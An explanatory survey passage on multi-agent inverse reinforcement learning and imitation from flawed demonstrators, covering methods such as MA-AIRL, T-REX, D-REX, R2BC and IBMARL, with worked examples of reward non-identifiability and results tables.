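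Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the best-known early method, MA-AIRL, on a variant of this idea. They objected that Nash equilibrium cannot accommodate flawed demonstrators because it assumes that agents never act suboptimally. In their variant, the agents take turns redrawing their actions, each responding noisily to the others' current actions. The joint policy is the long-run frequency of each combination of actions. On the narrow road with $\lambda=1$, each of the two good outcomes occurs 47% of the time, both drivers wait 6% of the time, and both go 0.3% of the time.

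Real drivers may have settled on one convention, such as Ana always going first. MA-AIRL can handle this because it fits each agent's action given what the others did. Under the true rewards, Ana has an 88% chance of going when Ben waits, and Ben has a 99% chance of waiting when Ana goes. The convention therefore fits the true rewards well, even though the model on its own would predict it only half the time.

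The rest of the method resembles multi-agent GAIL, with a discriminator for each agent, but the discriminator has a special form taken from single-agent work:

$$D_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i}+\pi_i(a_i\mid s)},\qquad f_i=g_i+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s)$$

An ordinary GAIL discriminator converges to 1/2 everywhere, so it contains no information about rewards. Here, $D_i=1/2$ means that $f_i=\log\pi_i$, so $f_i$ still records how strongly the agent favours each action. The term $g_i$ is the estimated reward. The $h_i$ terms account for a known ambiguity, because adding a quantity of this form to a reward doesn't change which policy is best.

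Yu and colleagues fix $\lambda$ at 1. If every agent is equally noisy, this only sets the unit of reward, but otherwise a noisier agent's inferred rewards come out smaller. They report that the inferred rewards correlated highly with the true ones and that the policies outperformed multi-agent GAIL. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020), Jeon, Barde and colleagues noted that MA-AIRL needs a lot of practice in the environment and had only been tried with a few agents. They proposed a more efficient version. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later descendants.

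### What one equilibrium leaves open

Even without noise or false beliefs, many rewards explain the same play in a game (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, 2025). *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies the whole set of rewards compatible with an observed equilibrium.

In one example, two hunters each choose stag or hare. They earn 3 each if both choose stag, 1 each if both choose hare, and nothing if they choose differently. In the recordings, both always choose stag. The learner can infer that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other stays with stag, which gives two inequalities for eight unknown payoffs. The payoffs for both choosing hare could be anything.

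One table that satisfies the inequalities is:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| First hunts hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under these rewards, it is also an equilibrium for the first hunter to hunt hare and the second to hunt stag. Agents retrained on them could settle on this equilibrium, and both would earn nothing under the true payoffs. In a single-agent problem, by contrast, all policies that are optimal for an inferred reward at least have the same value under that reward.

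Freihaut and Ramponi use quantal response equilibrium because the rate at which a hunter errs reveals something about how much better one option is than the other. A hunter who never errs reveals only which option is better. In their calculation, the first hunter has $\lambda=0.5$ and chooses stag 78% of the time, and the second has $\lambda=1$ and chooses it 89% of the time. If these $\lambda$ values are known and both hunters have the same payoffs, the learner gets two equations. Solving them shows that choosing stag is worth 3 more than hare when the partner chooses stag, and 1 less when the partner chooses hare. Both differences are correct, but the absolute payoffs remain unknown.

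They also argue that noise makes the equilibrium unique, but this is true only when there is enough noise. With $\lambda=1$, the narrow road example still has three quantal response equilibria: the one described above, its mirror image, and one in which each driver goes about 36% of the time.

Without an assumption such as identical payoffs, noisy behaviour reveals only averages. If $\mu$ is the first player's policy and $\nu$ the second's, the first player's reward $R$ must satisfy

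$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,R(s,a,b)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

The left-hand side is the reward for action $a$ averaged over the other player's actions, so outcomes that the other player rarely brings about hardly affect it.

Ben goes only 2% of the time, so we can infer very little from Ana's behaviour about how much she minds ending up nose to nose with him. A reward that makes her indifferent between that and letting him through fits her behaviour exactly as well as her true reward, provided that she gets 1.92 for passing instead of 2. If Ana were retrained on that reward, she would go whatever Ben did. Recordings of her with other partners, some of whom often go, would supply the missing equations if she knew how each of them behaved.

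Freihaut and Ramponi identify a class of zero-sum games in which the rewards can be recovered up to a constant. In these games, the reward is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one player's action. This excludes an immediate reward like the one in the road example, where the value of going depends on what the other driver does.

Their upper bound on the amount of data needed also grows with $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the probability of the rarest action. For an action that Ben takes 1.7% of the time, this factor is about 12 million. The amount of data actually needed may be far lower.

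In a small experiment, Freihaut and Ramponi tested whether goals inferred from unflawed demonstrators carry over to new situations. They inferred rewards from two agents playing an equilibrium on a 3-by-3 grid, then put an obstacle in the way. The cloned first agent never reached its goal, which gave the largest possible Nash gap, while agents trained on the inferred rewards did better with more data.

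### How well the practical methods do

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, build the averaging into their method, MAMQL. For each agent it learns

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

which is the long-run value of the agent's own action, averaged over what the others currently do. The agent then chooses noisily according to $\bar Q_i$. This turns each agent's problem into a single-agent one, so MAMQL can use the training objective of IQ-Learn and needs no discriminator. It then fits a reward function whose averages match those implied by $\bar Q_i$. Since many reward functions have the same averages, an extra penalty has to decide between them.

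The tests used three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, or more valuable ones that require both agents. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup, and in the driving task, four cars cross a junction. The table shows average rewards.

| | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behaviour cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
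| Separate IQ-Learn | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn given everyone's actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL matched the demonstrators at the junction but earned only 54% of their reward in Overcooked. Its error in recovering the true rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. MA-AIRL did much worse in these tests than Yu and colleagues had reported on their own tasks, perhaps partly because adversarial methods are hard to tune.

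The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so these results don't show whether the method can infer people's goals despite their mistakes. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases that the noisy-choice model cannot capture. No method in the table beat the demonstrators, though one would hope that agents that had learned the goal without the mistakes would do so.

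### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot determine from behaviour alone which model of human error to use, however much behaviour it observes. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

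Any reward function is then compatible with any policy $\pi$, because the planner could be one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. The waiting drivers might want to get through but be too timid, they might enjoy waiting and choose well, or they might hate waiting and reliably choose whatever they like least. Watching them on other roads doesn't help, since each explanation can be extended to cover the new behaviour.

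Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours the wrong answers. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One very short description gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, so everybody counts as perfectly rational. Reversing the sign of the true reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what people want from what they want to avoid.

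The claim that a sensible explanation is more complex than these is a conjecture, based on the argument that real biases are full of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but such a language would have the answer built into it. A better objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that people didn't learn these "normative assumptions" from behaviour alone.

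So the result still allows inference under fairly weak assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in work that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person with systematic biases. One can also fix the reward instead of the planner, as Laidlaw and Dragan did in Overcooked when they took the reward as known and predicted how people would fall short of maximizing it.

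### Demonstrators who declare how good they are

Other methods assume a limit on how bad each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines one optimal demonstrator with several worse ones whose maximum shortfall is known. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which concerns single agents.

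Each demonstrator $k$ has an occupancy measure $d_k$ and a declared bound $\epsilon_k$. A reward $r$ remains possible if, under it, no demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than the declared amount:

$$\max_{d}\; r^{\top}d-r^{\top}d_k\;\le\;\epsilon_k\qquad\text{for every }k$$

The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every constraint, so each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. To make the bounds comparable, Kim and colleagues scale rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

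Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, with reward $x$ for road A and $1-x$ for road B, where $x$ is between 0 and 1. The driver takes A 90% of the time and declares that their average loss from not always taking the better road is at most 0.1. If A is better, the loss is $0.1(2x-1)$, which never exceeds 0.1, so all such rewards remain possible. If B is better, the loss is $0.9(1-2x)$, which is within the bound only when $x$ is at least 4/9. The learner can therefore rule out every reward under which B is better by more than 1/9.

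Good coverage can also ensure that the truly optimal policy falls short by at most $\delta$ under every reward not ruled out, even without a nearly optimal demonstrator. Kim and colleagues require that, for any reward under which the optimal policy would fall short by more than $\delta$, some demonstrator has a larger shortfall than declared, which rules that reward out. Their condition for this includes that the declared bound is nearly tight, meaning that the demonstrator's shortfall is within $\delta$ of it under some reward that does make the optimal policy best.

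The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits the noisy-choice model to all the data at once. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower is better.

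| | Kim and colleagues, 1 demonstrator | Kim and colleagues, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second version, the learner inferred a nearly correct reward from demonstrators who each missed 19 of the 20 shortcuts. Kim and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect with a small language model and five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

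### Why the other methods fail, and what the bounds contribute

Maximum entropy fails because it treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour. For example, nine drivers who always take road B might join the good driver. Their declared bound is 1, meaning that they may be as bad as possible. If all ten have the same $\lambda$, A is chosen 9% of the time and the method infers that B is better. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the extra drivers leave the set of possible rewards unchanged. Kim and colleagues also prove that giving bad demonstrators a smaller fixed $\lambda$ doesn't fix the maximum-entropy method, because enough of them will still outweigh the good one.

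Methods that learn from rankings can fail even when every ranking is correct. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions, of which the first is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two almost always take the second, and one always takes the third. Each of the first three demonstrators is ranked above the last. Two of these three comparisons favour the second action, so the fitted model gives it all the reward and the best action none.

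This example is slightly unfair to ranking because it omits the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones, which would correct the error. The declared bounds are enough to identify the best demonstrator, since only that one has a bound of 0. Both counterexamples show how useful the declared bounds are, but neither tests recovery by coverage alone.

The method also has a limitation that extra coverage cannot fix. A constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, satisfies every constraint. So does a mixture of the constant reward and a small amount of any wrong reward, as long as that amount is no larger than the smallest declared bound. The constant part does not affect which policy is best, so an agent retrained on the mixture would optimise only the wrong reward. In the two-road example, $x=0.45$ remains possible, and a driver retrained on it would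 always take B.

The choice among the remaining rewards therefore matters a lot. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a poor baseline, such as random behaviour, by the widest margin. In the two-road example, this gives $x=1$, and the retrained driver always takes A, so it no longer makes the original driver's mistakes.

A more cautious option is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss, over all the remaining rewards, is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For the two roads, that policy takes A 90% of the time, just as the flawed driver already did, and has a worst-case loss of 0.1. Improving on the driver's behaviour means accepting some risk that the chosen reward is wrong.

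Wrong bounds are more dangerous than loose ones, which rule out little. Suppose that A is the better road, with $x=0.8$, and a driver who takes B 90% of the time declares a bound of 0.1. The constraints then exclude every $x$ above 5/9, including the true one. The learner gets no warning, because the constant reward fits any declared bounds and the set of possible rewards is therefore never empty.

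If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. This requires a performance measure that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

### Declared bounds for teams

If all members of a team share one reward, a learner could treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, and apply the method directly. The computation required grows quickly, however, because five members with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state.

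When team members have separate rewards, there may be no single best joint policy against which to measure their suboptimality. One could instead bound how much each member could gain by deviating alone, which the Nash gap measures. To check such a bound, the learner has to know how teammates would respond to deviations, which recordings often don't show. It would also need data from many teams, to see each role played alongside different partners. The members could declare their bounds honestly only if they too knew how their teammates would react.

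Even a correct bound of zero wouldn't mean that the team does well, since Ana and Ben can be in equilibrium and still earn little. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018) avoids this difficulty by studying two-player zero-sum games, where a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Its demonstrators play reasonably well but not at equilibrium.

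## Can the learner do better than its demonstrators?

A driver retrained on a correctly inferred goal could outperform the people who supplied the recordings. In principle, a learner can beat the average demonstrator just by copying one of the better ones, but to beat the best it needs something that no single demonstrator has. It can try to average out the demonstrators' mistakes, continue the trend from worse demonstrations to better ones, or use rewards and practice.

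### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained neural networks on text records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each network was trained only on games by players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and learned to predict the next character of the record. It was given no ratings, rules or picture of the board. In 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, the networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the Elo formula given earlier, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The network with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed that rating.

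The networks beat their ceilings only when they sampled moves at a low temperature. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each move's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\tau=1$ the network plays each move with the probability it learned from the data, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely move.

The proof starts by showing that an exact copy cannot win. If $k$ players contribute equally to the data in every position, a perfect fit is the average of their policies, and its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

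$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ shifts this average toward the players' most common move. Suppose the players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. An exact copy does the same. At $\tau=0.5$, the learner chooses the best move $0.16/(0.16+6\times0.01)\approx73\%$ of the time, and this approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner with a low enough temperature outperforms every demonstrator if the data come from one expert who makes random mistakes, or from several who are each reliable in some positions and random in the others.

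The vote works because the players make different mistakes. If they each chose the same blunder 60% of the time, the low-temperature copy would always choose it and so play worse than any of them.

In games played by the network with a ceiling of 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions.

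Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 network failed because stronger players' choices are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a 1500 player may not play like a noisy 2000 player. Moves in common positions did vary less as the rating ceiling rose, although positions common enough to measure come mostly from openings and endgames. A simpler explanation may be that a small network that is not given the board position cannot play much above 1500 whatever its data, which would also explain why the other two networks stopped at about that level.

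In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with invented facts so that they could control each expert's errors. A model trained on 100 experts, who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero but only near 20% at temperature 1.

They also describe two ways a learner can beat every expert when errors are not independent. The first works when experts contribute more data on the subjects they know. Suppose two drivers each act correctly 90% of the time on their home roads and 50% of the time on the other's, and each supplies 90% of the recordings made on their home roads. A learner that exactly copies the mix of actions in the recordings acts correctly $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.5=86\%$ of the time in both areas, while each driver averages 70% across them.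 The second way is to combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the country of birth, which neither expert could.

### Why a vote can fail in a team

These experiments involve one player or speaker at a time, and their results do not carry over to agents who must coordinate their choices. As in the example of the two workers with one ladder, taking each agent's most common action can produce a combination that no team ever used.

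Voting on joint actions avoids impossible combinations but can still produce a bad joint action. Suppose that on the narrow road both drivers wait in 40% of recordings, Ana goes first in 30% and Ben goes first in 30%. Most pairs get through, but they are split between two conventions, so waiting is the most common joint action and the low-temperature copy always waits.

A low temperature also removes randomness that an agent may need. In the betting game described earlier, player 1 shows tails only slightly more often than heads at equilibrium. A low-temperature copy always shows tails, so an opponent who shows heads wins 1 every round. Chess players never need this randomness, because they take turns and both see the whole board.

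However, a vote could help a team more than it helps a single agent if all the teams follow one convention and their members slip independently. In the earlier team of five mediocre members, each member usually succeeded, but the team failed more than half the time. Removing the slips would bring the success rates of both the individual members and the team close to 100%.

### Continuing the trend in ranked demonstrations

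The vote ignores which demonstrations were better. T-REX, a single-agent method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), starts from a ranking of the demonstrations. It uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences to fit a reward for each state, so that higher-ranked demonstrations earn more in total. The learner then practises in the environment to maximise this reward, and may end up performing better than any of the demonstrations.

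For each of eight Atari video games, the demonstrations were 12 recordings of a partly trained program. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four, but it failed completely in Hero:

| | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX can learn from imperfect rankings. Paid volunteers who compared videos of the recordings picked the better one in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX trained on their choices still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

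A strict ranking of recordings of the same length also rules out the constant reward that Kim and colleagues' constraints always allow, because a constant reward would give those recordings equal returns.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which creates its own ranking. It clones the demonstrator, replaces a growing share $\varepsilon$ of the clone's actions with random ones, and ranks the noisier runs lower. Features that become rarer as noise increases are probably ones the demonstrator wanted. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. Both papers report the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, and a user without access to rewards could not choose this way.

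The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrations' average return $J^D$. With $J^*$ for the best possible return, it is enough that

$$J^*-J^D\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's behaviour is from optimal, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state. The demonstrator must fall far enough short of the best policy to leave room for these errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. With a reward error of 0.01, the demonstrator's return must be more than 2 plus $\epsilon_\Phi$ below that of the best policy. With an error of 0.1, the gap must be more than 20 plus $\epsilon_\Phi$. Replacing $J^D$ with the return of the best demonstration gives the condition for beating that demonstration.

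The learned reward's largest error counts even if it occurs in a state that no demonstration contains, and an improving learner is likely to enter such states. For example, if higher-ranked drivers finish sooner and brake less, a reward that continues this trend is highest for a driver who never brakes. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that was higher for long games with no clear winner. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the learner scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeating a trick it had found. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

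With several agents, adding noise can even reverse the ranking. Take clones of the two village drivers who always wait, and let each act at random with probability $\varepsilon$, going half of those times. With $q=\varepsilon/2$, the payoffs used earlier give each driver an average of

$$3q(1-q)-4q^2=3q-7q^2$$

At $\varepsilon=0.2$ this is 0.23, compared with 0 without noise, because usually only one of them goes. D-REX would still rank the noisy runs lower and learn to avoid going, because its theory assumes that more noise makes the clone worse. That assumption fails for a team stuck in a bad convention.

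In the StarCraft experiments described earlier, training a team on a reward fitted to GPT-4o's preferences worked little better than cloning the selected recordings. Both methods learned from fixed recordings, though, whereas T-REX relies on practice to find better play. *TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX's ranking step to fixed recordings for single agents. A person ranks some of the recordings, and a reward fitted to those rankings then labels every recording for a learner that never practises.

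### When the recordings include rewards

If the recordings contain true rewards, the learner doesn't have to guess what was good, but it may still lack evidence about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) works out which evidence a learner needs to find an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.

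In their example, player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell shows what player 1 wins. The data contain plenty of examples of three cells and none of the fourth:

| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays B | never recorded | 0.75 |

If the missing number is 0, the equilibrium is A and X, because player 1 would do worse by switching to B and player 2 would do worse by switching to Y. If the missing number is 1, the equilibrium is B and Y. The data are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which equilibrium is right. If both players choose by coin toss, their possible gains from deviating still add up to 0.25 in either game, and no other policy has a better worst case.

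Recordings of equilibrium play alone would be even less informative, since they would contain only one cell. Cui and Du prove that it is enough for the data to cover every situation that can arise when one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. No weaker coverage condition is enough. For example, when the missing number is 0, the learner needs the equilibrium cell and the two cells reached when only one player switches, but not the cell for B and Y.

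The algorithm estimates each player's expected return pessimistically where data are scarce. This gives a bound on the total gain from deviating that is proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recordings and $C^*$ measures how rarely the data contain the necessary deviations. The bound also grows with the size and length of the game.

Recordings of weak play can therefore be more useful to the learner than recordings of perfect play. A thousand recordings of A and X contain only one of the game's four payoffs. Beginners who choose at random soon produce all four, so the learner can compute the equilibrium even if no beginner knew it. This works only because the data include rewards. Without them, the learner would see four equally common outcomes and have no reason to prefer any of them.

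Random play becomes less useful in long games. If two players each choose between two actions at each of ten steps, random play produces any given sequence of actions about once in a million games. Players who are mostly sensible but sometimes experiment would probably cover the important situations better.

A team with one shared reward needs less coverage if the only goal is a high total reward and one program controls every agent. The team is then effectively a single agent, and Cui and Du note that single-agent methods can succeed when the data cover an optimal policy, however much bad play the data also contain. AlberDICE, which also used rewards, still performed well on the narrow bridge task when recordings of random play were added.

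### Teammates frozen in the data

Many offline methods train each agent separately, as if its teammates would keep doing what they did in the recordings. Hedman and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a game in which two agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, and both earn $xy$. The best outcomes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The first agent updates $x$ using the rate at which the reward changes with $x$, which is $y$. If it takes $y$ from the data, it raises $x$ when the recorded average of $y$ is positive and lowers $x$ when that average is negative, whatever its teammate does now. Suppose the recorded averages are 0.1 for $x$ and −0.1 for $y$. The first agent moves down to −1 while the second moves up to 1, and they end with a reward of −1, the worst possible. This can happen even if the data covers every pair of numbers and the learner knows the reward function exactly.

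In another of their games the reward is

$$-(x^2+y^2)-4x^2y^2+5xy$$

which has two peaks of about 0.56, where both numbers are near 0.61 or both are near −0.61. If the recorded values of $y$ average zero, the last term gives the first agent no direction on average, and the other terms pull $x$ to zero. The same happens to $y$, so both agents settle for a reward of 0.

CODA, Hedman and colleagues' remedy, updates the recorded teammates. It trains a diffusion model on the joint recordings and uses it to generate new ones, favouring those that the agents' current policies would be likely to produce:

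$$\tilde p(\text{recording})\;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(\text{recording})\,\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_t\log\pi_{\text{current}}(a_t\mid o_t)\Big)$$

The generated recordings change as the policies change, so each agent can respond to what its teammates do now. CODA found the best outcome in both games. Generating more recordings like the old ones did not help.

The results were weaker when two agents jointly controlled a simulated running robot. CODA scored highest with data from a whole training run or from good policies, but its lead over the second-best method was at most 1%, about the size of the standard error. With data from medium and poor policies, it did no better than the simpler diffusion method. Hedman and colleagues suggest that as the team improves, its policies soon move toward actions that are missing from poor data, and the diffusion model cannot reliably generate those actions.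 If so, CODA helps least when the demonstrators are poor, which is also when there is the most room to improve on them.

An offline team has to move away from the recordings to improve, but doing so risks a breakdown. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways to turn estimated values into a policy. One moves each agent towards higher estimated value while penalising distance from the data. The other imitates the recorded actions, giving better ones more weight, as MisoDICE does. Going slightly beyond the data can help a single agent, but in a team even small departures caused severe losses, because each agent's change alters the situation for the others.

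The value estimates can also fail on their own. Adding up a separate value for each agent is stable, but the sum cannot represent an action that is good only when a teammate takes a matching action. In a small game with a safe reward of 7 and a risky reward of 8 that required coordination, the additive method chose the safe option, while a neural network that combined the agents' values found the better one. But on a larger task, the same kind of network made the estimates grow exponentially, even with expert data, because it fed each agent's errors into every agent's next update. Rescaling the values during training restored stability.

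A team trained this way may also struggle when agents are combined in ways the data did not include, or when the environment changes. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods often fail in these cases.

### One teacher, one robot at a time

A learner that can practise does not have to learn everything from demonstrations. For robot teams, though, even a starting set of demonstrations is hard to collect, because one person can't steer three robots at once. Round-Robin Behavior Cloning (R2BC; Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) lets the person steer one robot while the others act on what they have learned so far. The person then takes over the next robot, and each robot periodically learns to copy the actions the person chose for it.

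In four simulated tasks with two or three robots, R2BC matched or beat a single network that cloned near-optimal demonstrations of the whole team. Mattson and colleagues attribute this to the clumsy teammates, which push the controlled robot into awkward positions, so the demonstrator has to show recoveries that a perfectly coordinated team never shows. As in Cui and Du's theory, the useful recordings show one competent agent alongside others that misbehave. However, part of the advantage comes from using separate networks, because in two of the tasks, cloning the near-optimal demonstrations into separate networks also did much better than cloning them into one.

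On three physical robots, R2BC earned 3.25 times the reward of whole-team cloning in a navigation task and 5.9 times in a block-pushing task. Only the block-pushing difference was statistically significant, although the navigation difference became significant when a supervisor could briefly correct a stuck robot. The whole-team demonstrations came from a person working three joysticks across two game controllers, so the comparison mainly shows how hard it is to demonstrate for a whole team. R2BC is still a cloning method, and its designers don't expect it to do better than the demonstrator.

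### Practising beyond the teacher

Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (IBMARL) (Zhang et al., 2026) adds a known team reward and practice. It keeps the R2BC clone $\mu$ fixed and trains a new policy $\pi$ for each agent. At every step, each agent has one action from its clone and one from its new policy, so three agents have eight possible combinations. Critic networks estimate the value $Q$ of each combination, and the team usually carries out the one with the highest estimate. One robot can therefore follow its clone while another follows its new policy.

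The critics also decide how strongly the clone should influence training. With $o$ for what the agents observe, the new policies minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(o,\pi(o))\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(o)\,\|\pi(o)-\mu(o)\|^2\big],\qquad g(o)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(o,\mu(o))-Q(o,\pi(o)))/\beta}}$$

The weight $g$ is near 1 where the clone's actions look better and near 0 where the new policy has become better than the clone. After training, each agent runs its new policy without the clone or the critics.

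The four test tasks are Navigation, where three agents travel to separate goals; Buzzwire, where two agents guide a ball through a narrow corridor; Balance, where three agents lift a beam with a package on it; and Transport, where three agents push a package. Rewards are rare or hard to find in all of them. The table shows average returns, which for Balance are success rates. "Best alternative" is the better of two methods that also combine demonstrations with practice.

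| | Navigation | Buzzwire | Balance | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −17.9 | −71.2 | 0.372 | 37.2 |
| R2BC clone | −48.7 | −137.5 | 0.287 | 15.7 |
| Practice without demonstrations | −43.9 | −194.6 | 0.001 | −0.05 |
| Best alternative | −19.6 | −85.9 | 0.014 | 0.35 |
| IBMARL | −20.9 | −68.9 | 0.423 | 21.3 |

IBMARL beat the demonstrator in Buzzwire and Balance. Its lead is small in Buzzwire, about one and a half standard errors, and clearer in Balance, although the demonstrator succeeded in only 37% of attempts there. In Transport, IBMARL stayed far below the demonstrator, which delivered the package only 28% of the time. The demonstrations mattered most in Balance and Transport, where a team without them almost never finds a reward. The alternative methods had the same recordings and clone policies but didn't let the clone act during practice, and they learned almost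 nothing in these two tasks.

Choosing between the clone and the new policy separately for each agent made a large difference only in Transport. When all agents had to follow their clones or all had to follow their new policies, the team's return in Transport fell from 21.3 to 15.3, no better than the clone's. In Balance, removing the pull towards the clone lowered the result from 0.423 to 0.333, below the demonstrator's.

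One of the researchers also demonstrated Buzzwire in 24 attempts, 13 of which reached the goal. IBMARL scored −87.7, compared with −109.4 for the better alternative and −143.4 for the clone. IBMARL overtook the clone after about 123,000 steps of practice, less than half as many as the alternatives needed. Zhang and colleagues don't report the person's score, so the experiment doesn't show whether IBMARL surpassed its human demonstrator.

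The number of combinations doubles with every extra agent and passes a million at 20, so larger teams would need a way to choose that takes less computation. IBMARL also needs a hand-written team reward, which imitation was meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning the reward from human preferences instead. The team would then train on a learned reward, as T-REX did when it scored zero in Hero.

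## What does imitating human traffic reproduce?

Driving is the leading real-world case for multi-agent imitation because it combines nearly all the difficulties described so far. The demonstrators are people, whereas most of those in the earlier experiments were computer programs. Every recorded driver is a different demonstrator. Some drive badly, none say where they are going or how much of a hurry they are in, and each reacts to the others.

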